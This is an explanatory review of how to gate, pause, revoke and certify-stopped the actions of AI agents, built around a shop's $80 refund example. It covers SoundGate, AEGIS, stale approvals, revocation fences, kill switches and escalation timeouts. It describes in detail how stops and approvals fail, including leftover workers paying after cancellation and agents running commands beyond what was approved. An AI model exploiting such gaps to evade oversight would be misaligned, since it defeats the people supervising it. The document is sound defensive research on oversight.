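The argument mostly serves to classify the options, but it also rules out a framework that runs effects in parallel, relies on the step's own schedule to control them, and still guarantees that a pause will hold them all back.

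### Five checks in a fixed order

The wrapper tells the gate which run the effect belongs to, whether it needs approval, and its key, a name that identifies the effect. The gate then works through five rules and applies the first that fits:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the effect.
2. If it has already released the same effect in this run, it refuses the effect as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the effect, it refuses.
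4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

Suppose the shop has marked only the refund as needing approval:

| What happens | Rule | Gate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool asks to pay the customer $80 | 4 | Hold |
| The email tool asks to send the confirmation | 5 | Release |
| The supervisor approves the refund | None (this is a decision) | Release |
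| The framework repeats the step and asks for the same refund again | 2 | Refuse as a duplicate |
| The supervisor stops the run, and a leftover worker thread asks to send a voucher | 1 | Refuse |

The gate doesn't solve the problem in the second row. Rule 5 doesn't require it to check whether the supervisor is still deciding about something else in the same run, so it releases the email, as the frameworks did. The gate held the parallel actions in Khan's tests because he had marked them as needing approval. A team that installs the gate still has to mark the email as needing approval or send it only after the refund.

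The order of the rules matters too. The cancellation check comes first, so a late approval can't trigger a refund from a stopped run. The duplicate check comes before the approval check. In the reverse order, a repeated step would send the same refund to the supervisor again, and a second approval would pay the customer twice.

The gate also helps when the supervisor presses Stop after the harness has dispatched the refund call. The stop only has to reach the gate before the tool requests a release. The tool can keep running, but the gate won't grant the release.

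The gate blocks a repeated action only if the repeat has the same key. The developer can name the effect, for example "refund for order 1042", or calculate the key from the arguments of the call, including the amount. Some frameworks issue their own identifier for each call, but if they issue a new one when a step repeats, the gate treats the second refund as a new effect. Khan describes such mistakes as failing safely, since the gate never releases the same key twice, but a shop can still pay $160 under two keys. The gate also treats the same refund in a new run as new, though if the refund needs approval, the supervisor has another chance to notice the repeat.

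### No leaks, and about a millisecond

Khan's 1,200 runs with live models produced 215 leaks without the gate and none with it. The other 985 runs don't test the gate, because the model never requested the combination of calls that causes the leak.

Khan also checked whether SoundGate lets legitimate work through. GPT-4o attempted the same 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with and without the gate, and a program approved every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent requested, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Three tasks succeeded only with the gate and five only without it. Khan attributes these differences to the models' randomness, which seems right given that the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to measure a small effect on success.

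The gate can also handle about 12,000 requests a second when 128 programs send them at once. A single program that waits for each answer manages only 124 a second, because the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, which takes about ten milliseconds. The 1.1-millisecond figure probably comes from a faster mode that keeps decisions in memory. In that mode, a restart seriously weakens the gate because it loses every stop order. Saving the orders to disk seems worth the ten milliseconds, and even 124 requests a second is far more than a support agent needs.

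*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes another gate, an interceptor that patches the software libraries through which agents call models. It catches each tool call, searches its arguments for signs of an attack, checks them against the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, though a chart in the same paper gives 8.1. The slowest 1% took 23.1 milliseconds or more. AEGIS does more work per call than SoundGate, so the figures don't show which is better built. Both delays are small compared with the second or more that a model takes to reply.

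AEGIS also treats parallel actions differently, by preventing the agent from running any tools or calling the model again while a call waits for a person to decide. The email should therefore wait without anyone having to mark it, but harmless lookups wait too. Yuan and colleagues tested attacks, delays and false alarms but report no test with parallel calls.

Khan also used proof software to check the gate's rules. The proofs cover a model of the rules, not the finished program, so he compared the two over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Although the gate has only five rules, it was evidently hard to implement correctly. An early version could release a held effect if the tool repeated the request with approval switched off, and then release it a second time when the supervisor approved the original request. Random testing exposed that bug, and model checking found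 another. Khan is SoundGate's sole author and tested it himself.

### Closing the other routes

The hard part of installing a gate is complete mediation, which means that every effect must pass through the gate. The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, but Khan considers the main effort to be finding every tool with an effect in a large codebase. He describes several ways to enforce complete mediation, but none of them covers everything.

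| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Effects of the tools it surrounds | Any tool the developer forgot |
| A program that scans the source code | Direct calls to known tools outside the wrapper | Calls assembled while the program runs, and code inside other companies' libraries |
| Network rules in the operating system | Connections from the tool to anything except the gate | Shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine |
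| Rules on files and system calls | Those remaining channels | A tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system |

The operating-system rules make the biggest difference because they stop a tool that a developer forgot to wrap. The network rules make its first attempt to contact the payment company fail with an error, and someone has to fix the tool before it can do anything. With wrappers alone, the tool would work normally and nobody would notice that it bypasses the gate.

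On Linux, Khan enforced the network rules either by putting the tool in an isolated network that contains only the gate, or by loading a small filter into the core of the operating system that checks each connection's destination. He repeated his repair tests for all five Python frameworks inside the isolated network. The gate still worked, and the system refused every outside connection from an unwrapped tool. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool tried to write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. The restrictions blocked all three actions, which succeeded without them.

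Under these rules, the refund tool can reach only the gate, so it can't reach the payment company even after the gate releases a refund. The shop therefore needs another program, outside the restricted area, to hold the payment company's key and send the released refunds, much as He and Yu's broker does for cloud changes.

That arrangement also deals with refunds sent from outside the machine, which rules on that machine can't block. Such refunds can come from a second pipeline or an employee's laptop that stores the payment company's key, or from work that the pipeline has already sent to another service. AEGIS has a larger gap, because it covers only calls that go through the libraries it has patched.

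No technical rule can make the approval trustworthy. SoundGate requires a cryptographic code with each decision, which prevents a stranger from forging a decision. The code doesn't help if someone has stolen the secret used to generate it or tricked the supervisor into approving the action.

### An approval can go out of date

Khan's gate can't recall an effect it has already released, so a stop that arrives between the release and the payment is too late. Much more can change between an approval and the action it permits. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) built an example with a coding agent working in several sessions at once. One session read a file and asked for approval to change it. While that request waited, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. The system then released the first session's change, which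 overwrote the newer version.

In one live run, the system released an approved change even though the file was no longer the version the reviewer had seen. Nobody had withdrawn the first approval, and the system's checks of the requester, the file, the requested action and whether the permission was still in force all passed. It didn't check whether the file had changed since the review. This was the only such case in the experiment, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

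The remedy is to record the file's revision number in the approval and compare it with the current number when the change is made. Zhang and colleagues tested this check in 300 scripted cases. The check blocked all 160 changes whose file had since changed and applied all 140 whose approval was current, while the original method applied all 300. Letting approvals expire after a fixed time would be a poor substitute, because a short limit penalizes careful reviewers and a long one leaves time for the file to change.

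If the system compares the revision numbers and then writes the file, another session can save a change in between. The check and the write therefore have to be one atomic operation, which means that nothing else can happen between them. Databases have long offered such operations. For example, the shop could tell its own database to add $80 of store credit only if the order is still at revision 7.

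The revision number doesn't cover everything an approval depends on. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a deployment whose approval is withdrawn just before it runs. The software hasn't changed, so a revision check passes. The paper proposes commit-time authorization, which requires the service that makes the change to confirm, in the same operation, that a current approval covers exactly this change and that the facts behind the approval still hold.

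In 300 runs with an approval service and a separate ticket system, he compared several ways of checking:

| Check | Someone withdrew the approval before the check | Someone withdrew it between the check and the write |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket's revision number only | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Approval and revision, followed by a separate write | Refused | Change goes through |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

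Two services that can't share one atomic operation can use a reservation, which is a short-lived permit for one exact change. The approval service issues it, and the ticket system uses it up in the same operation as the write. But a reservation remains valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval behind it, so ten-second reservations can add up to ten seconds to the stop latency. They could probably be much shorter. When 16 programs changed different records at the same time, a limit of 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.6% of the changes in every repetition.

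For the $80 refund, the payment company would have to accept such a reservation, and the shop can't force it to. The best the shop can do is check immediately before it sends the request, which still leaves a short gap.

Some approvals never covered the action that ran. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, one product ran a script that somebody had rewritten since the user approved it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't include, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they don't reliably show how often this happens in other products. But they show why an approval should name the exact action. If the supervisor approves "refund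 for order 1042" and the key doesn't include the amount, the tool could refund $800.

A check can also go wrong when every fact it finds is true. Suppose one manager approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 will find both, although the only live approval is for version 7. The program has to check that a single approval meets both conditions.

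Strict checks cause additional refusals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models requested two changes to a ticket at once, and both were approved for the same version of the ticket. The first change raised the version number, so the second no longer matched its approval and the system refused it. Changes to a field the agent had never read also led to refusals. When 16 programs tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time. Tying the approval to the facts that matter, such as an order's delivery status, avoids many of these refusals, but someone has to decide correctly which facts those are.

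### Inside the framework or outside it

Khan prefers a gate outside the framework. The framework's own scheduling caused the failures, so he argues that a rule built into it may have the same fault. An outside gate works with any framework and keeps working after upgrades, and a company can install it without waiting for the maintainers. He connected the same gate to all six frameworks and to Temporal without changing their source code.

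There is also a good case for putting the gate inside the framework. The framework has the information about which actions belong together, so it could hold the email along with the refund without separate instructions. It can also end a tool or return control to a program that has waited too long, while an outside gate can only refuse the effect and leave the rest running. Some frameworks already avoid repeated effects or reject tools they couldn't stop safely, which shows that their developers can solve these problems. With an inside gate, the company also doesn't need another service that can break down. If SoundGate is unreachable, every effect that depends on it waits.

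The check can also go in the service that stores the result. Santos-Grueiro ran 24 cases on browser, ticket and workflow systems, first with the systems making the full check themselves and then with his separate monitor, CommitGate, in front of them. Both setups allowed all 12 authorised changes and refused all 12 unauthorised ones. CommitGate was no safer, but it gave clearer reasons for some refusals and let several services share the same code.

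This suggests putting the final check as close to the effect as the company can. For store credit, the check would go in the shop's own database. For a refund through another company, it would go in an outside program that holds the payment key and checks for a stop just before sending the request. Better pauses inside the framework would still prevent wasted work and confusing messages, but the shop wouldn't have to rely on them.

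### Which actions should wait for a person

Checking at the gate whether somebody has stopped the run takes milliseconds, so every effect can go through that check. Getting a person's approval takes seconds or hours, but only some effects need it. Gating every effect therefore need not make the system too slow or wear out the reviewers. SoundGate separates the two steps, and even an effect that needs no approval has to pass the check for a cancelled run.

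If a shop makes 1,000 refunds a day and a supervisor spends 45 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 12.5 hours. Reviewing only the 40 largest takes half an hour, and she may look at each more carefully. Khan mentions that people tend to trust what software proposes, but he leaves the quality of their decisions outside the gate's task. Yuan and colleagues didn't test their reviewers, so neither study shows how many requests a person can judge well.

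AEGIS lets low- and medium-risk calls through and holds high- and critical-risk calls for a person to review. It stopped all 48 attacks in a collection that Yuan and colleagues compiled, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that resembled a known attack.

Even a 1.2% false alarm rate would produce 120 false alarms a day in an agent system that makes 10,000 harmless calls daily. If the system also faced five real attacks that day and caught them all, 96% of its alarms would still be false, and a reviewer might soon start approving flagged calls without reading them.

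The sorting can also miss the cases a shop cares about most. AEGIS checks for 22 patterns, such as malicious database commands and attempts to read password files, and a fraudulent request for an $80 refund contains none of them. To catch it, the shop needs its own rules about amounts, customers and orders. The risk rating also shouldn't come from the model that requests the refund.

Reversibility is a useful second test, if the shop asks who would have to cooperate in undoing the action. It can delete an internal note by itself. To recover a refund it needs the customer's money, and it can't recover an email at all once the customer has read it. A sensible policy might look like this:

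| Action | Check for a stop | Wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Add an internal note | Yes | No |
| Refund up to $100 | Yes | Only once the hourly total reaches a limit |
| Refund more than $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently delete a customer's account | Yes | Yes |

For some payments, the shop first reserves the money and later collects it. Approval belongs at the collection stage, because releasing a reservation is usually easier than returning a payment. Khan points out that the gate doesn't release the reservation itself, so if the supervisor rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until another program releases it.

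Any such policy knowingly lets some harm through. A fraudster who learns the limit will ask for $99, and ten fraudsters will ask for $990 in total. Lowering the limit catches more fraud but sends more honest customers to the queue, so the shop has to choose how much of each to accept.

A system that sorts actions one by one also misses the dependencies between them. When an action is held, any action that depends on it should wait too, even if its own risk is low. For example, if the refund is held, the confirmation email should be held with it.

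## How can a stop reach delegated tasks, queued work and issued credentials?

Khan's gate blocks every effect of a cancelled run, but only if the effect passes through it under that run's name. By the time the supervisor presses Stop, the refund agent may have passed work to a second agent, left messages in a queue or given another program an access token. Any of these can move money after the refund agent's process has ended, and some may be on another company's computers.

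Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority a carrier. The shop might have six kinds:

| Carrier | How it can still pay a customer |
|---|---|
| Sub-agent | It runs elsewhere and finishes the refund it received |
| Queue entry | A worker program picks up the message "refund order 1042" and pays |
| Scheduled job | A timer starts a batch of refunds at midnight |
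| Retry | A refund request that failed goes out again after ten minutes |
| Reservation | A service that has set aside $80 of store credit completes the transfer |
| Access token | Any program with a copy can request another refund |

Delegated tasks, queued work and issued credentials each need their own remedy. Ending the agent's process doesn't remove refunds already waiting in a queue, so somebody has to empty the queue. If a timer adds new refunds every hour, somebody also has to find the timer and turn it off.

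### What cancelling a task promises

Long jobs in the Model Context Protocol run as tasks. The server returns an ID, which the client uses to check progress or ask the server to cancel the job. The protocol's July 2026 revision made tasks an extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

*Airlock* reported that a server doesn't have to stop work on a task when it receives a cancellation request. Under *Tasks*, the draft rules for a Model Context Protocol extension, the server only has to acknowledge the request with an empty reply. The task's status may then stay "working", and the task may still end as "completed". Even "cancelled" means only that the cancellation came before the task was complete, so a task that sends ten refunds could have that status after sending six.

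The rules also let the client delete everything it knows about a task as soon as it requests cancellation. A shop that does this loses the ID it needs to find out whether the refund went through. It can't ask the server for a list of tasks either, because the new version dropped that function, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both MCP and A2A. The shop should keep the ID and check the task until it reaches a final status, then compare the result with the payment company's records.

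A2A's documentation makes a similar promise. For one client library, pub.dev's *cancelTask method* warns that a task may have finished already or may not support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the cancel command says to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but this doesn't prove that the task will have no further effects. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a client that tries to subscribe to updates on a cancelled task in version 1 of A2A gets an error, so the shop couldn't learn that way if a leftover worker paid the customer after the cancellation.

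A2A lets a client list its tasks on one agent's server by conversation and status, so the shop can find the open ones and cancel them one at a time. If that agent has passed part of the work to an agent at another company, the shop may not know that the second task exists.

Anduril, a defence technology company, documents a more informative way of handling cancellation in its task manager. If no agent has received the task yet, cancellation is immediate. Once an agent has the task, it decides whether it can cancel, and if it can't, it must return an error that explains why. A supervisor who gets a refusal knows she has to stop the payment somewhere else, whereas an acknowledgement may lead her to think it has been stopped.

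Zhu and Wang don't criticise the protocols for guaranteeing so little. A remote agent may already have sent an email, and a cancel command can't unsend it. The danger is treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

### Three confirmations and a late payment

The supervisor could also take away the agent's permission. Many online services use OAuth, a standard under which a program receives a token that lets it act for a user within limits. An OAuth revocation is a request for the issuer to invalidate one named token. As Zhu and Wang point out, this doesn't necessarily cover tokens derived from that one, services that have stored an earlier approval, work that a service has already accepted, or effects that never depended on the token.

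They use a counterexample to show that cancellation, revocation and ending the process can all succeed without stopping an effect. The version here uses the shop's refund and illustrative times. A payment worker at another company makes refunds for the support agent and also does jobs for the shop's returns department.

| Time | What happens | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20:00 | The agent reserves $80 and puts a refund message in the worker's queue | Nothing |
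| 10:20:05 | She cancels the agent's task | Cancellation accepted |
| 10:20:06 | She revokes the agent's token | Token revoked |
| 10:20:07 | The agent's process ends | Process ended |
| 10:20:30 | The worker reads the message and pays out the $80 | Nothing |

All three confirmations are accurate. The worker pays, using its own credentials, because its queue accepted the message before the stop.

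Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment, but it would also halt the returns department's jobs. If the shop leaves the worker running and changes nothing else, the worker can keep using the support agent's withdrawn permission. A good stop has to block that permission everywhere without affecting the worker's valid one.

### One recorded cut and a fence at each service

Zhu and Wang's protocol does this by attaching the stop to the permission from which all the work derives, which they call the root. Each root has a number, called its epoch, that goes up when someone retires the permission. Suppose the support manager's permission for the refund agent is at epoch 7:

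1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger makes one permanent record, the cut, that retires epoch 7 and moves the root to epoch 8. The same record fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 7.
2. **Stop issuing new authority.** From that record on, the ledger refuses to create, pass on, revive or widen any permission under epoch 7. The agent can't start another sub-agent or obtain another token.
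3. **Put up the fences.** Every service where effects can commit installs a fence and then refuses anything that relies on epoch 7. If it accepted an effect before the fence, it must produce a signed receipt for it.
4. **Account for every message.** Each message between services has a unique ID. The records must show that it was sent before the cut and how it ended. Either the receiving service accepted it as work that the check covers, a fence refused it, or it expired.
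5. **Return a verdict.** Each service signs a report, and a separate verifier combines the reports.

The verifier returns "quiescent" only if every fence is in place, every earlier effect has a receipt, every message is accounted for and no remaining work depends on epoch 7. It returns "not quiescent" if it finds something that can still act, or an effect that got past a fence, even if other evidence is missing. If it finds neither but evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "indeterminate". Waiting alone doesn't change either of these results to "quiescent".

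If the worker requests the queued refund after the cut but before the payment service has installed its fence, the payment still commits. The protocol allows this as long as the service issues a receipt. The stop latency therefore lasts until the final fence is in place, and every payment in that interval counts as overshoot. A certificate of quiescence proves that no more effects can follow and accounts for the late ones, but it can't show that the stop came before the next effect.

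Each service uses its own log to determine whether an effect came before or after its fence, so there is no need to compare the payment service's clock with the ledger's.

### How two empty queues can hide a refund

Suppose a sub-agent sends the worker a refund message at 10:21:00, and the message takes two seconds to arrive. At 10:21:01 the shop checks both services for waiting work. Both correctly report none, because the message has left the sub-agent's outgoing queue but hasn't reached the worker's incoming queue. The message arrives at 10:21:02, and the worker then has a refund to pay.

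Asking again may not help, because a message can always be between services when the questions arrive. Zhu and Wang instead compare three lists, which must contain exactly the same messages:

*messages recorded as sent* = *messages listed at the cut* = *messages with a recorded ending*

The comparison uses IDs because equal totals can hide a missing record. If the sub-agent sent messages 41 and 42, and the worker recorded an ending for message 41 twice, both totals would be two even though message 42 had no recorded ending.

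If every service has really installed its fence, a late message under epoch 7 can't cause a payment anyway. The accounting matters mainly for the proof, because it can reveal that the sub-agent sent a message to an unlisted service, which therefore has no fence. That message would have a record of being sent but no record of how it ended, so the verdict couldn't be "quiescent".

Computer scientists have long studied the related problem of how to tell when a computation spread over many machines has finished. Their methods also have to account for messages in transit, but they test whether every process is idle. That condition is too strict for a stop, because the returns department's work can safely continue. It is also too weak, because a timer set for midnight can cause a payment even if every process is idle now.

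### Keeping work that has a separate permission

The protocol records which combinations of permissions would be enough for each piece of work, and which combination the work is using. If either the support manager's permission (*A*) or the returns department's permission (*B*) is enough, the record contains two sets, {*A*} and {*B*}. If the work needs both, the record contains one set, {*A*, *B*}.

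Suppose a job is using {*A*} when the manager retires *A*. If {*B*} is also enough, the protocol can switch the job to *B* in one indivisible step. The ledger checks that *B* is current, makes the authorisation decision again and issues a single-use receipt. The job itself must not change, so nobody can use the switch to turn an $80 refund into an $800 one. If the job needs {*A*, *B*}, it no longer has sufficient permission without *A* and has to end.

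This prevents a stop from interrupting unrelated work, but it can also let through the payment the supervisor wanted to stop. If she retires *A* because the ticket is forged, and the returns department's permission also covers the refund, the worker may switch to *B* and pay the fraudster. Retiring *A* ends only that permission, so a supervisor who objects to a particular payment also has to reject the payment itself.

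### Seventeen scenarios on one machine

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the ledger, the fence and a worker that continues after a cancellation. They ran 17 scenarios, and all 17 had the expected outcome. In seven of them, the worker tried to make a late effect:

| What was in place when the worker tried | Scenarios | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
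| Retired permission, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired permission and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, after the ledger had restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The same, from a process that had opened the ledger before the cut | 1 | Refused |

In the first three rows of the table, the worker had started the job before anyone intervened, and it confirmed the cancellation before it attempted the effect. Only the fence changed the outcome. Retiring a permission in a central ledger is therefore not enough when a service has already accepted the work.

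The other ten scenarios tested the protocol's bookkeeping. In one, a service accepted one effect before the cut and another between the cut and the fence, and the verdict became "quiescent" only after both had receipts. In the two scenarios with missing evidence, the verdict remained "indeterminate". In another scenario, the ledger refused a job that needed *A* and *B* but presented only *B*.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program that checks the record of each run. They altered valid records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's send event to after the cut, and then recalculated all the checksums so that the forgeries looked intact. The checker therefore had to find the contradiction in the recorded events, and it rejected all 44 forgeries.

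The tests ran on local software, with no network requests or real payments. The services were labels in a test program, and the effects were entries in a file. The results support the logic of the protocol and this implementation of it, but they can't show whether a payment company would agree to install a fence, or how quickly. The same two people designed the protocol, the scenarios and the checker.

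The proof covers every possible run only if its assumptions hold. The most demanding assumptions are that the list of services is complete and that every service reports all the work it holds. If the refund agent saved the payment company's key in a spreadsheet, and a service outside the list uses that key, the certificate could be wrong.

### Services that nobody can certify

The protocol can return a positive verdict only if the service provides reliable evidence that old work has ended. The service might answer queries about that work, enforce a fence, let work expire at a known time or issue a final receipt. Without any of these, the shop can't tell whether a refund is still waiting at the service, so the protocol can only return "indeterminate", however long the shop waits.

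A basic MCP or A2A service could easily fall into this group, since an acknowledged cancellation isn't enough. The shop can do better by keeping the payment company's key in a program of its own, as the previous section recommended for the gate. The shop then controls the fence, and no more requests leave once it is up. For requests that left earlier, the shop still needs an answer from the payment company, such as a record of which refunds it accepted.

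An "indeterminate" verdict is still useful because it identifies the service the supervisor can't account for. She can block that service's network access or ask its operator to check by hand. But if the service never recovers, she won't get a certificate and has to decide how long the shop can keep its other refunds on hold.

### Credentials that expire without being told

A much simpler method is to issue short-lived tokens and, after a stop, not renew them. Revocation has to reach every service that accepts the token, but expiry still works if the network fails or the supervisor doesn't know where the copies are.

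If the agent renews its token only when it runs out, the delay averages half the token's lifetime and can last all of it, as with the broker's polling. For an agent that sends a refund every ten seconds:

| Token lifetime | Average overshoot | Maximum overshoot | Renewals per hour for 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 refunds | 90 refunds | 200 |
| 1 minute | 3 refunds | 6 refunds | 3,000 |

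Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage but increase the load on the issuer, and if the issuer fails, legitimate work stops sooner. The figures also assume accurate clocks. A payment service whose clock is 30 seconds slow will accept a token for 30 seconds after it expires. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as evidence only if the time source is trustworthy and clock error and other delays have known limits.

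Expiry doesn't stop the queued refund, because the worker pays with its own credentials. It also doesn't stop the midnight job if the job can obtain a fresh token when it starts. The shop can fix much of this with a small version of the fence, by putting the permission's epoch number in every message and requiring the worker to check it against the current number just before paying. An expiry time in the message would be simpler, but on a busy day it would also discard legitimate refunds that had waited too long.

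A small shop whose refunds all go through one gate may not need the full protocol, because short-lived tokens and a check at the gate would block payments attempted after a stop. The more elaborate accounting is worthwhile when several companies can each commit effects and the shop must prove to someone else that all of them have stopped.

### Kill switches that block the agent

Commercial kill switches mostly act on the agent's identity or its access to a model. Axios reports that MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower control, which blocks an agent only at model proxies where an administrator has applied the policy. A model proxy is a program between the agent and the AI model it uses. The product doesn't quarantine agents automatically, so a person has to review the flagged behaviour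 first.

An agent that can't reach its model can't plan another refund, but a refund already in a queue may need no further model calls. If the payment worker is an ordinary program, the switch doesn't affect it, and the customer in the counterexample still gets the $80.

A MuleSoft blog post makes the much broader claim that, under quarantine, every model proxy blocks the agent, neighbouring agents stop accepting its requests, and automatic retries become "completely inert". The claim about retries is plausible if they have to pass through a protected proxy. The post gives no test results, and a company that relies on the claim should check whether its queues and scheduled jobs use such a proxy.

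MuleSoft also distinguishes a hard stop from a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish. A soft stop deliberately allows some work to continue after the stop is issued. It may suit an agent that has become too expensive, but it's a poor choice for one that is paying fraudsters.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, has a kill switch that blocks new tokens. To use it, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. No alarm triggers the switch automatically, so the stop latency includes the time taken to notice the problem and complete all three steps. Administrators also need to know how long the agent's existing tokens will remain valid. If other agents use the same authorisation server, disabling it would presumably stop them getting new tokens too.

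### Revocation as a legal act

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose giving legal force to the withdrawal of an AI agent's authority. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registry would list each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. A legal document that software can read would define what the system may do, and software would check each act against that document as it occurs. Revocation, which they call "the legal kill switch", would end the system's authority.

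They argue that current protocols can establish that a company gave an agent technical access, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. After the late refund, the shop, the worker's operator and the payment company might therefore disagree about whether the worker still had permission at 10:20:30. A common legal record of the withdrawal of permission could help them resolve the dispute, even though the money had gone.

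To prevent the refund, the payment service would have to check the current legal status before accepting it. Like a fence, revocation would then take effect only after the service had received notice of it, and would not stop requests at any service that doesn't check. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits and empirical validation among the open questions, so there is no evidence yet of how quickly a legal revocation would take effect.

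They also argue that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority, because the law weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. Declaring the agent's authority revoked may not meet that standard if the company leaves its payment queue running. They cite, among other cases, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A shop that revokes its agent's authority only on paper probably couldn't blame the agent for the next refund either.

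## What happens to unfinished work while a person decides, or after a stop?

While a gate holds the $80 refund for the supervisor's decision, the customer waits, the confirmation email can't go out, and other customers may need the same agent. After a stop, the agent may have completed only one of two steps that belong together, and the shop may not know whether the payment company received the last request.

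### From the trigger to the answer

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a complete procedure for an escalation. It is an internet-draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one author's proposal, not an adopted standard, and the September 2026 version expires in March 2027. A specification can't show how well a procedure works in practice, but this one specifies many details that an organization would otherwise have to decide for itself.

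A controller outside the agent runs the procedure. It starts an escalation when, for example, company policy requires a person's approval or the agent reports that it needs one. For the refund, the steps would be:

1. The controller puts the agent's session into a pending state and rejects every attempt to change an order, whatever permission the agent presents. The agent can still look things up and make plans.
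2. The controller sends a signed request to the first person on an ordered list, with a summary of the order and of what the agent could do after an approval.
3. That person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds. If it runs out, the request normally goes to the next person, whom the controller must notify within 30 seconds. If a message fails to arrive, the controller moves on immediately.
4. When someone on the list decides, the controller checks the signature and carries out the decision. It rejects any later answer to the same request, so a second supervisor can't approve the refund again.

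Sato defines six decisions:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Approve | Refund the $80 |
| Approve with constraints | Refund the $80, but only if the payment starts within ten minutes |
| Redirect | Send a replacement parcel instead |
| Terminate | End the session and revoke the agent's permission |
| Defer | Take more time to decide |
| Approve with payment | Give the agent a larger budget, if it has run short of computing resources |

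Even after the supervisor approves the refund, the controller checks it against the company's rules, and the refund doesn't go out if the rules forbid it.

The table does not include plain refusal. Sato provides it for only two kinds of request, both made before an action, and notes that its status is unsettled. For any other request, a supervisor who only wants to refuse the refund has to give the agent something else to do or end its session.

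It's also unclear how much work the hold covers. In one passage it blocks every change in the session, while in another each order has its own hold. If the supervisor is considering order 1042, the first passage means the agent can't change order 1043, but the second seems to allow it. Two companies could both follow the draft and build systems that behave differently.

With three people on the list and ten minutes each, the request can take up to 31 minutes to reach the end of the list, including two handovers. Each person can also defer once, for up to their original limit, which raises the maximum to 61 minutes. The money stays in the shop's account throughout, but an honest customer may have to wait an hour.

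### When nobody replies

Sato requires the company to choose in advance what happens when a time limit runs out. If no one on the list has answered, the default is to suspend the work until someone resolves the issue, and the only alternative is to end the session.

Other designs differ in what they do when the person doesn't reply. *Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping verifiable records of agents' actions, treats a timeout as a rejection. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a framework for scheduling agents' steps, cancels the waiting step. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, pauses until a reply arrives.

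HiveMQ makes software that can run agents in factories. By default, an agent that has asked for approval waits five minutes and then acts as if a person had approved, according to the manual page *Set Human Oversight*. Administrators can have the software skip or cancel the action instead, and HiveMQ recommends cancelling high-impact actions. One product doesn't show which default is most common.

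| After the time limit | If the ticket is forged | If the ticket is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The fraudster gets nothing | The customer has to ask again |
| Pass to another reviewer | The next reviewer may catch it | The customer waits longer |
| Keep waiting | The fraudster gets nothing yet | The customer may never get an answer |
| Proceed | The fraudster gets $80 | The customer gets $80 after a short delay |

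Suppose the request arrives at 12:00 while the supervisor is at lunch. Under "proceed", the refund goes out at 12:05 unless she objects, even if she hasn't seen the request. The request is therefore only a notice with a chance to veto, and it protects the shop only while somebody is reading the messages.

A fraudster can also send forged tickets faster than she can review them. If each review takes 45 seconds, she can finish six in five minutes. If fifty forged tickets arrive together, the shop pays the other 44 without a review, at a cost of $3,520. At night, when nobody is on duty, it pays all fifty.

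HiveMQ suggests a short timeout followed by "continue" as one option for unstaffed hours, but only for actions that can safely run without approval. Sato is stricter, ruling out automatic approval for high-value actions and for any action that company policy has sent to a person, and allowing it elsewhere only if the company's rules permit the action. A shop whose policy requires a person to approve refunds couldn't let them be approved automatically under Sato's rules.

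Administrators also need to check which timeout default applies. HiveMQ describes its strictest setting, "controlled", as one where an action runs only after explicit approval. But according to the same page, the general timeout settings, which are initially "continue", apply at every level of oversight unless a more specific setting replaces them. Anyone who relies on "controlled" should set the timeout to "reject" and test it by leaving a request unanswered.

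Refusing a held action may do more harm than letting it proceed if the action is itself a stop. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks for permission to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. A hold can also help an attacker, because anyone who can trigger escalations can block an order until the escalations end. Sato therefore requires limits on how often an agent can trigger them.

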